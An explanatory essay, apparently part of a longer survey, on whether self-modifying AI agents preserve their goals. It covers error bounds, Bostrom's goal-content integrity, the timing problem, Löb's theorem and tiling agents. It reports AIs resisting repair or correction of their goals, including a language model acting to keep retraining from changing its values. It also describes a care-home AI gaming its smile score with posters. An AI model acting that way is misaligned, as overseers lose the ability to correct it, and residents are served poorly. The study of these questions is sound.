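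"Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify" studies realistic agents with four kinds of flaw. An agent may choose actions that fall short of the best available by up to a small amount ε, or it may choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too low a discount factor γ. For each flaw, the paper calculates the most value the agent could lose from step t onward, with discounting restarted at step t.

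Only imperfect choice gets worse with time. The limit on the loss is

loss at step t ≤ the smaller of ε / γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ)

The reason is discounting. If the agent's successors will lose an amount δ at step t, the loss counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when the agent makes its first choice. The agent may tolerate anything up to ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the limit grows by about 11% a step:

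| Step | Most that the agent can lose, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it would play perfectly for 66 steps and then lose on purpose forever. At each step it replaces its policy with the next in a long chain, and the policies from the 67th onwards are the bad ones. At the start, the discounted loss from all the bad steps is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or just under 0.01, so the first policy is within its permitted error. The second policy is one step closer to the bad steps, so its error is 11% larger, and so on down the chain. If the agent could not modify itself, it would still be using its first policy at step 67, and that policy is off by at most 0.01 in every situation.

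The limit in the table is also an average over what the agent might observe, so the damage can come much sooner in an unlikely case. For example, the successor that resigns against one rare opening might never win again after that opening. This would lose at most 9 from the next step on, with a probability of one in a thousand, so the expected loss is at most 0.009. The nearly perfect maximiser may therefore accept this successor, although the perfect one turned it down.

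Agents that discount more heavily can deteriorate faster. If ε is 0.1% of the maximum value, an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can lose everything by step 67, while one with a γ of 0.99 can't do so until step 689. The first agent's loss is acceptable by its own standard, because it always gave step 67 little weight. The people who built it may care a great deal about that loss, particularly if they chose a low γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

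### Why mistaken knowledge doesn't compound

The other three flaws cause losses that don't grow over time. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function judges each successor by that same function. Theorem 16 guarantees that the successor will be just as good by that function, so the agent's error persists through every modification but doesn't grow. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε = 0.01 per step, the agent can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by at most 0.01, the maximum loss is about 1.65.

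A constant loss can still be large, for example when an agent is too impatient. Suppose the right value of γ is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It must choose between seven perfect steps followed by nothing and seven worthless steps followed by perfect ones for ever. At γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent takes the first. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2. The agent therefore loses 86 out of a possible 100, even though its beliefs and utility function are correct.

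The result about wrong utility functions also requires the error to be small for every possible history. The smile detector in the care home did not meet this condition. It was roughly right about family visits but completely wrong about posters, so no small ε describes its error, and the limit becomes larger than everything the agent could lose. The error does not grow if the goal is nearly right everywhere, including in situations that only the agent would think of creating.

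Any real system makes some imperfect choices, and Tětek and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent with that flaw may deteriorate exponentially, whatever its other flaws. They don't claim that a typical agent would behave like the one that plays 66 good steps and then gives up, and their model includes no one who might notice the problem and correct it. They suspect, but haven't proved, that more realistic models of error would show a similar pattern in the long run. They also leave open whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself.

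Setting ε to zero in Tětek and colleagues' formula gives Theorem 16, with a much shorter proof. They also make a small correction to the theorem, pointing out that the equality can fail on histories to which the agent assigns zero probability. The correction has no effect if the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, as Everitt and colleagues assume.

### A hundred modifications at 99%

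A cruder calculation applies to modifications that go wrong by chance. Suppose each modification has a 99% chance of preserving the system's goal, independently of the others, and a lost goal never comes back. The chance that the goal survives 100 modifications is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It falls below 50% after 69 modifications. For the goal to have a 99% chance of surviving all 100, each modification would need a 99.99% chance of preserving it.

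The total risk from repeated self-modification depends heavily on whether the risks of each modification are independent. If the only danger is a flaw in the system's method of modifying itself, and there is a 99% chance that the method has no flaw, then the chance of survival is 99% after one modification and still 99% after a hundred. Real risks are probably a mixture of independent and shared ones. A bug in one update is mostly separate from a bug in the next, but a system that misunderstands its own goal will probably misunderstand it every time.

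Error correction can improve the odds dramatically. Omohundro expects systems to store their data redundantly and with error detection, and to guard their utility functions above all. Suppose a system keeps several copies of its goal, each modification damages each copy with a probability of 1%, and after every modification the system restores all the copies to whatever most of them agree on:

| Copies | Chance of losing the goal per modification | Chance that it survives 100 |
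|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the copies fail independently and that the goal is stored apart from whatever the system is changing. A language model's goals aren't stored separately in its weights, so if it compared its new weights with a copy of the old ones, every improvement would look like damage. Copies also can't help when a goal keeps its wording but changes its meaning, as happened to the diamond-making system when it learned nuclear physics. Someone would have to check that the successor still pursues the same thing, perhaps with a proof.

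People could also repair a goal after the system has lost it. If each modification has a 1% chance of losing the goal, and people manage to repair a lost goal half the time at each step, the chance that the system has the right goal settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%, instead of shrinking towards zero. But the damaged version has to allow the repair, and a realistic agent would resist it just as its predecessor would have resisted the damage, so the repair is much easier to make before the new version takes over.

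## Must a rational agent protect its goals?

Writers on advanced AI often treat keeping one's goals as part of being rational, for much the same reason that Omohundro gave. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to work towards its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The claim covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will routinely drop instrumental goals as it learns more, much as a chess player will give up a queen to win the game.

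Bostrom considers preserving final goals more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program can move to another computer, copy itself exactly, swap memories or download new skills, so it has little need to preserve any particular body or set of memories. He suggests it might make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values, in which case an agent that kept running but lost its goal would not have survived.

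Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He takes no position on whether a goal can itself be irrational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on a Wednesday. The man's preferences may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Goal-content integrity therefore has to follow from good planning alone.

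### When changing a goal serves it

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is the storage problem that Omohundro noticed. Another arises when an agent misses out on deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others check the change. Other agents may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. Or the agent may already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

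He adds a stranger case, in which an agent believes similar agents exist elsewhere and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs. The agent might make itself altruistic towards them because that would be evidence that they had done the same. But it could get an equivalent result by acting altruistically on each occasion without changing its goal.

People change their final goals too. Someone deciding to have a child may not care much about the future child, or even like children, but can predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that the person's existing goals could explain this change. They may want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which requires the change of heart.

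Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the case about trust. Their paperclip maker adopts its partners' interests as its own because partners who trust it will help it make more paperclips. Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips a day alone, or 300 with access to a partner's mine. The partner will share the mine only with a machine that has the partner's interests among its final goals. Serving those interests would take up a third of the output, leaving 200 paperclips a day. That is still twice what the machine could make alone, so adopting the partner's interests serves its original goal.

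The partner must be able to inspect the machine's goals, because otherwise the machine could pretend to have changed and keep all 300. The change also has to last, so if the mine runs out, the new machine will keep looking after its partner, although the old one would have stopped. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function, the one that best influences how others treat them. This offers people some hope of becoming partners whose interests an AI adopts, but they would first need a reliable way to read its goals, and nobody has one for a language model's weights.

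A threat could have the same effect as an offer. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and keeps the one it has. Then a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to switch, so switching might now lead to more paperclips than refusing. Whether it switches may depend on its decision theory, its rule for choosing actions, because an agent known never to give in to threats may receive fewer of them.

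In the mine and kidnapping cases, the agent judges the change by its old goal and ends up with a different goal. Even an agent that always judges the future by its present goals may not keep them, because it is protecting the result it wants, and keeping the goal is only the usual way to get that result.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, even in the usual case. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies only on means-rationality.

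One of their examples, in a slightly simplified version, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that will preserve her goal, and she knows that if she doesn't press it, the goal will vanish overnight. She spends the first day painting, leaves the button alone, and never finishes the wall. The argument that she has made no mistake runs as follows:

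1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On the first day, Marian has her goal and does that day's painting.
3. On the second day she does no painting, but she no longer has the goal, so nothing requires her to paint.
4. At no time, then, does she have a goal and fail to take the means to it.
5. So means-rationality doesn't require her to press the button.

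Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent can drop a goal without making an error in means-rationality. They do not claim that AIs will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

The conclusion seems odd partly because people tend to imagine human cases. In a well-known example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. But Gandhi also thinks killing is wrong, which gives him a reason to refuse the pill whatever his goals are. A paperclip maximiser needn't think there is anything wrong with a world with few paperclips. A person might also have a worse life after losing a goal that mattered to them, whereas an AI may have no well-being to lose. The convergence argument is supposed to apply to any superintelligence, so it can't assume that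 the agent has moral beliefs or a life that can go badly.

Some philosophers hold a view of instrumental rationality that allows for this result. On this "wide-scope" view, rationality forbids the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape the combination. Someone who wants to be fit and believes that this takes exercise, but doesn't intend to exercise, could start intending to exercise, stop wanting to be fit, or stop believing that exercise is necessary. Critics object that these options don't seem equally rational, and that giving up an inconvenient belief seems especially bad.

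Coherence is only one of the things that matter to a choice. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes what it would be coherent for someone to do from what they have reason to do. Marian might be coherent throughout and still have had a good reason to press the button.

### Did Marian go wrong on the first day?

One critic rejects step 4 of the argument. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she keeps that goal. She therefore fails to take a necessary means to her goal while she still has that goal.

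Southan and colleagues anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means it needs. If Marian threw away her only brush, she would wake up the next day wanting to paint but unable to. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure comes. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal when the failure comes.

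The critic seems to be right about goals that concern what happens in the world. Suppose a dying woman wants her sister to have her house. Unless she writes a will, the house will go to someone else after her death, when she no longer has any goals. If she never gets round to writing it, she has plainly failed to take a necessary means. Southan and colleagues could point out that, unlike Marian, she never abandons her goal. But their reason for the exception, that the failure comes when the agent no longer has the goal, applies to both women.

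Their argument works better for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. Someone who plans to have soup tomorrow doesn't usually mind if they wake up wanting a sandwich. In another of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons it on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. If we count failures by the goal she had on Monday, keeping it leads to none and abandoning it leads to one. If we count only failures of a goal she has at the time, both choices lead to none, so she may do either. The second way of counting seems natural for a goal like having soup, but not for wanting one's sister to have a house.

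Several readers thought that the argument applied only to short-sighted agents. Suppose a machine can take either of two actions that each produce 10 paperclips today, the second of which also changes its goal to baking cakes from tomorrow. The actions are equally good if its current goal counts only today's paperclips, but the second is much worse if that goal counts every paperclip it will ever make, and the machine can predict this before it acts. A machine with the longer-term goal is like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges all its later steps by its present utility function.

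Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on whether an agent is short-sighted. An agent could use its current goal to look far ahead and still treat failures as irrelevant if they come after the goal has gone. He thought the real disagreement was about what counts as having a goal. He defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, while one of his critics argued that something an agent could give up without caring about the result would hardly count as a goal. An AI's designers can settle this for a particular system if they write its scoring rule themselves. If the rule adds up paperclips over all future days, whatever goal the system has on those days, the system will protect its current goal, and whether philosophers would call it irrational for not doing so makes no practical difference.

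In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter argued that people will probably build AIs that protect their preferences, because humans more or less do this and present AIs seem to do it a bit too. Southan found this plausible. He said the paper denies only that instrumental rationality by itself gives us a reason to expect goal preservation. The commenter's argument needs more assumptions than Bostrom's, and we couldn't infer much from it about a superintelligence completely unlike people or present AI.

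### How far does the general argument reach?

Philosophers have also examined whether the argument applies to as many goals as Bostrom supposed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to do if its basic desires were chosen at random, and he finds a bias towards preserving them. Suppose, for example, that an agent prefers one of two boxes and will choose between them tomorrow. It will certainly take the box it now prefers if it keeps its desires, but only half the time if they are replaced at random overnight. But this comparison uses today's desires to evaluate tomorrow's choice, and Southan and colleagues deny that means-rationality requires an agent to do so.

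Bostrom's argument depends on the idea that some actions "promote" a very wide range of goals, so it needs an account of what promoting a goal is. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither supports Bostrom's argument.

Another gap appears when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that staying on may help an agent with one of its goals without helping with its goals as a whole, so it may not resist being switched off. The same is true of goal preservation. Suppose the care-home AI wants its residents to be content and also wants the staff to be able to correct it. Resisting a correction might help with the first goal but defeat the second. The AI would resist only if it expected doing so to serve its goals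 better overall, including its goal of being correctable.

The general argument gives good reason to expect agents to preserve their goals if they care about distant outcomes and use their present goals to plan for them. It gives much less reason to think that every capable AI will be that kind of agent.

### Why would an AI have a fixed goal at all?

The writer nostalgebraist has asked why people assume that advanced AIs will have fixed goals. An agent organised entirely around a fixed goal may well prefer to keep it. But that doesn't explain why an AI would become such an agent, and people, the most intelligent agents we know, aren't obviously like that.

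One answer is that goals may start out unstable and become stable because stability is useful. A commenter illustrated this with Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. The human and the werewolf want different things, so each has a reason to restrain the other. Human Alice might chain up the werewolf or look for a cure. Or the two might agree to merge into one agent with a compromise goal, since both lose when they undo each other's work.

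The gain from such an agreement can be large. If a machine alternates daily between two goals, and each day spends five hours building for its current goal and five hours demolishing what it built for the other, it never finishes anything. If it agrees under both goals to stop the demolition, each goal gets ten hours of useful work every other day. The machine can recognize this gain without having a stable goal. It would always prefer stability, but which goal it wanted to make permanent would depend on the day.

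This answer explains why a system might stabilise, but it gives no reason to expect the lasting goal to be the one the designers wanted. Which goal lasts may depend on which happens to be in control when the system first becomes able to make its goals permanent, or on which has the most bargaining power. The answer also assumes that the system can foresee the conflict and make a binding agreement with its later self. If a system couldn't do this, its goals might drift for a long time.

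Others defended fixed goals as a simplification. A mind that keeps changing what it pursues will still often find money, computing power and knowledge useful, so many of the standard worries about AI apply to it anyway. An agent also won't have a large effect on the world if each of its actions undoes the last. Researchers concentrate on stable agents because they can analyse them, whereas they can conclude almost nothing about a mind that might rewrite itself into anything. This is a sensible way to do theory, but it assumes stability and leaves open whether real systems will have it.

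A third commenter rejected the whole picture, arguing that systems that learn acquire many values, which vary in strength from one situation to another, and that they sometimes need new ones. Someone brought up to be kind and not to steal may find that these values don't settle which charity to support. They might then adopt the principle that one should produce as much happiness as possible. But the principle also applies to theft, and may imply that one should steal from a rich man to feed ten poor people. The person can then reject the principle, limit it to charity, or amend it until it conflicts less with what they already believed. The commenter argued that moral philosophy works this way, and that AIs with many learned values will probably go through something similar.

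If this is right, an AI could adopt new values without betraying its old ones, and human and AI values could overlap partly instead of matching completely or not at all. How much overlap is enough still depends on what the AI can do. Current language models seem closer to this picture than to a machine with one written goal, since nobody gave them a single utility function. Yet researchers have observed a language model acting to keep retraining from changing its values, so a system may not need a written goal to protect its values.

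### Can an AI reason its way to better values?

In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AI would think about its goals, see that they were foolish, and replace them with better ones. An AI considering a change to its values can only judge the proposed values by its current preferences. Those preferences may favour some revisions, but there is no reason for them to favour the ones people would like.

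Curiosity is one of their examples. People enjoy finding things out, and most who think about it are glad they do. An AI without this enjoyment could still investigate whatever it expected to be useful, by estimating what the information would be worth and what it would take to get it, so it would already have the practical benefits of curiosity. If someone suggested that it also learn to love discovery for its own sake, it would judge the change by its present standards, and might conclude that the change would achieve nothing except wasting some of its time. Similarly, an AI could learn exactly why people like cheesecake, including how sugar and fat affect the brain, without acquiring any reason to give itself a taste for it.

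The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig expects autonomous AIs to revise their final goals. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), he observes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can operate without human guidance, and take for granted that its goal is fixed. Philosophers usually reserve the word for agents that can decide for themselves which goals or principles to follow. Totschnig argues that the usual reason for doubting that AIs could do this, that changing a final goal makes it less likely to be achieved, rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are. In his view, an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so a general AI may well change its goal as that understanding develops.

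This could happen to the care-home AI when a better understanding of psychology leads it to divide "contentment" into two things. Its old goal didn't distinguish between them, so it can't keep that goal unchanged and has to decide what to pursue.

Totschnig's conclusion is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say. The care-home AI will use its existing preferences to choose between the two meanings of contentment, because it has no other basis for choosing. But those preferences may be too vague to determine the answer, and two copies of the AI might settle on different goals after reading the same books in a different order. So an AI can use its current preferences to guide every revision and still end up with a different goal.

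An AI that revises its goals could also end up with better ones if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would recognise and want to act on. Bostrom allows for this but points out that an AI could be very good at planning and still lack the ability to grasp such facts. To improve its goals this way, an AI would have to be rational in a richer sense than the one he uses, and someone would have to know how to build that kind of rationality into it.

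People's moral progress doesn't settle the question either. Someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse has usually learned something about animals, but it changed their mind because they already cared about suffering. An AI that already cared about people might likewise notice that it had been ignoring the shyest residents in the home, and start paying attention to them. The version that counts smiling faces could notice the same residents, learn how lonely they were, and correctly conclude that more posters would raise its score faster than keeping them company.

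## Can an agent check that its successor keeps its goal?

An agent that wants to keep its goal must be able to tell which successors share that goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes it can. A real agent would have to check, which is hardest when the successor is more capable than the agent.

The chess agent can't work out every move that a stronger successor would make, because it could then play those moves itself and would already be as strong as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares build on this point in *Vingean Reflection* (2015) and name it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms. Vingean reflection is reliable reasoning of this kind.

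People often reason this way about experts. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict the result, because the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win and is very good at chess. The chess agent needs to conclude something similar about its successor, that it will choose its moves in order to win, even if the agent can't predict what they will be.

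Standard decision theory is little help here. Backward induction, a textbook method, works back from the end of a game, so the agent must settle what it would do in every later position before it can make its first move. If each side has 30 legal moves, looking five moves ahead for both players means considering 900⁵ lines of play, or about 590 trillion. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* contrasts this method with a "Vingean agent", which can act without having planned all its future actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, traces the difficulty to Bayesian decision theory's assumption of logical omniscience, which is that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The successor's code and the position on the board together determine its move, so a logically omniscient agent that knew both would already know the move.

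Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that use formal proofs. They think real systems are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. A proof can cover every move a successor might make without listing them.

### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, applies this idea to self-modification. It runs two programs side by side. One deals with the world, for instance by playing chess, while the other searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would yield more expected utility than keeping the present code. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, present code, environment and utility function. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches.

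If the machine keeps its current code, the search continues and may find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, the machine evaluates every rewrite by its present utility function, so it would change its goal only after proving that the change served the old goal.

Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. If a new routine lists the legal chess moves twice as fast, the machine could prove that it returns the same list as the old one in every position. It would be much harder to prove that a new way of judging positions wins more games, since that depends on the opponents. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof from the machine's axioms, so the machine may pass over rewrites that would have helped. And if the axioms describe the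 opponents wrongly, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and still lose after adopting it.

A different problem comes up when the machine rewrites the proof search itself. The new version will act on proofs that the present version has never seen, so the present version has to trust those proofs in advance.

### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which in turn approve similar agents. The paper calls this tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest agent of this kind fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

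Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Logicians write T ⊢ φ when T proves the statement φ. A proof is a string of symbols, and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers, so T can also express the claim that T proves φ. The symbol for that claim is □φ. Löb's theorem is then:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

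In words, if T can prove the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can prove φ. A consistent T can therefore prove □φ → φ only for statements that it proves anyway, even though □φ → φ only expresses confidence in T's own proofs. If T proved it for "0 = 1", for example, T would also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". In symbols, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
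2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves □ψ → φ, by the equivalence. It can verify that it has proved ψ, so it proves □ψ as well, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning about itself, so T ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. The theorem assumes that T ⊢ (□φ → φ). Combining this with step 2 gives T ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. That is what ψ amounts to, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. T can verify that it has proved ψ, so T ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ φ.

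### Why the agent cannot approve its own twin

Suppose the care-home AI takes an action b only if it can prove that b leads to its goal, G, which is that no resident comes to harm. It is considering a successor with the same goal, the same rule and the same formal system, T, which searches for proofs a thousand times faster. To approve the successor, the AI would have to reason as follows:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves b → G. The AI can establish this by reading the successor's code.
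2. The AI has to prove that G will hold whatever the successor does. For every action b that the successor might take, it therefore needs to get from "T proves b → G" to b → G itself.
3. So T has to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for each of those actions.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions where it already proves b → G.

The AI could look for all those proofs itself before approving the successor, but it would then be doing the successor's thinking in advance. For some actions, such as turning off the heating in January, a reliable system has no proof that everyone will be unharmed. The AI therefore can't rule out that its successor will find a faulty proof that such an action is harmless, and act on it.

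The successor shares the AI's goal and logic, and it need not be flawed for this difficulty to arise. The AI would have the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself or with its own future self.

### A chain that runs out

An agent can trust proofs in a formal system weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₂, because T₃ lets it infer φ from "T₂ proves φ". Löb's theorem prevents it from making that inference for its own proofs.

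| Generation | System it reasons in | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None in the series |

An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a hundred rewrites in a row. If it rewrites itself every hour, it will reach T₀ in just over four days. It could still do nearly all the mathematics an engineer uses, but it could not approve another rewrite, because the series contains no system weaker than T₀ for its next successor to use.

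Designers could postpone this for a very long time. A system that combines all the numbered ones can justify trust in any of them, so the agent's first rewrite could install a successor that uses the trillionth. A trillion rewrites is probably enough. But the designers would have to trust the strongest system from the start, with nothing stronger to justify that trust, and each generation would trust only a weaker version of its own reasoning. This is a rather unsatisfying account of why self-trust is reasonable.

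### Trust without end

Another idea is an endless series of systems, each of which vouches for the next. Logicians can construct such a series without contradiction, but *Embedded Agency* points out that agents who trust their future selves without a reason will put off tasks forever.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent has to press a button eventually, and any day will do. Each morning it may leave the job to the next day's version if it can prove that the button will eventually get pressed. It knows that the next version will also act only if it can prove this, and it trusts that version's proofs. It therefore concludes that the button will get pressed, and leaves the job to the next version. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each version's reasoning is free of contradictions, but its conclusion is false.

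Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains a repair, parametric polymorphism, that keeps the countdown but never specifies where it starts. All generations use the same axioms, which include a symbol κ for some whole number of at least 1. If κ is greater than 1, the axioms allow one step:

from "the system proves φ(κ)", conclude φ(κ − 1)

Suppose the care-home AI has to prove that no resident will come to harm for κ days, counting today. Its successor takes over tomorrow and will act only on a proof that the κ days from then on will be harmless. From this, the AI may conclude only that the κ − 1 days from tomorrow will be harmless. But it can prove that today is harmless, which makes κ days in total. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way, with the same axioms. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the AI never infers a statement from a proof of that same statement.

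The disadvantage is that the agent knows nothing about the size of κ. It might be 1, so the agent can never prove that it has time for a job that takes ten days. If its goal were to press the button within κ days, it would have to press it today. That avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent also can't wait when it has a good reason to.

The results also cover only simple ways of choosing. *Embedded Agency* mentions satisficers, agents that look for any option above some threshold. A chess satisficer could accept a move it had proved good enough, but it could not weigh a queen sacrifice that wins 70% of the time against a quiet move that wins 60%. An agent that maximises expected utility has to make such comparisons.

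### Betting on mathematics

Löb's theorem is about proof, which an agent that assigns probabilities doesn't need. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The agent would still need sensible probabilities for statements that it could settle in principle but hasn't had time to, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7."

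Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about facts that an agent could calculate but hasn't. One usual defence of its rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This defence depends on the bookmaker knowing no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has worked out a digit of π can win for certain against someone who hasn't, and nobody would call the loser irrational.

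*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a weaker requirement. It describes a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays 1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price of a share is the system's probability for that statement. The traders are computer programs that must run reasonably fast. The prices count as good if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

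Suppose the market always priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 0.30 for digits that nobody had calculated yet. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sold a share in each of these statements would gain an average of 0.20 per share. The prices therefore have to move towards 0.10, unless a fast program can find a pattern in the digits. When someone calculates a digit, the price goes to 0 or 1.

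Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a system of this kind comes to trust its later self. Conditional on its later self giving a statement a probability above 0.9 after much more computation, its present probability for that statement is about 0.9 or more. The later self has thought for longer and may know things that the present one can't work out, so the system trusts a more capable reasoner without predicting what it will conclude. An agent that reasons by proof would need a stronger proof system to trust its later self in this way.

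The guarantees hold only in the long run, so the system's early probabilities can be almost anything. The known procedure for calculating them is also far too slow to use. Trusting a successor's beliefs is different from trusting what it will do, which requires a decision rule as well.

### Decision rules that recommend themselves

Demski and colleagues study which decision rules an agent would be content to keep. A property of an agent tiles if an agent that has it sees no reason to change it, and an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version given the chance. The same definitions apply between people and machines, so an AI that trusted its programmers in this sense would not want to interfere when they tried to change it.

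Some well-known decision rules don't tile, meaning that an agent using one can have a reason to replace it with a different rule. In one example, a being called Omega, who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth an average of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse. If that agent hears about the game before the toss, it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays.

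Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. An agent that uses it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. A tiling theorem follows almost immediately if the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, and if its rewards and punishments depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, another then produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen every future action isn't trusting anyone.

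A more realistic agent makes each choice when it comes up, but it may then fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a green button and a red one, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being green, then pressing green has an expected value of $10p and pressing red $5(1 − p), so it will press red whenever p is below one third. Such an agent would willingly rewrite itself to press green both times.

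Their main theorem is that, if there are no such traps and certain other conditions hold, an agent choosing one action at a time never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't know what it will do later, only that it will use the same decision rule, so it trusts its future self in the abstract way that Fallenstein and Soares wanted.

The other conditions are strong. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent also has to know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that it almost breaks the Vingean principle. They call their results mathematical sketches. They expect a better theorem to combine updateless decision theory with something like logical induction, but an earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto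 to do this produced a poor version of the decision theory and no tiling theorem.

They also expect that theorems about learning agents will always have to restrict self-modification somehow. An agent learns whether a change was good by observing what follows, and it never finishes observing the consequences of a permanent change.

### What tests leave out

Engineers can reasonably object that nobody builds AI this way. Practical systems accept a change if the new version does better on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the proofs and instead tests each rewritten version on programming tasks. Testing works for systems too complicated to prove anything about, including language models, and it can reveal a designer's mistaken assumptions about the world, which a proof would rely on.

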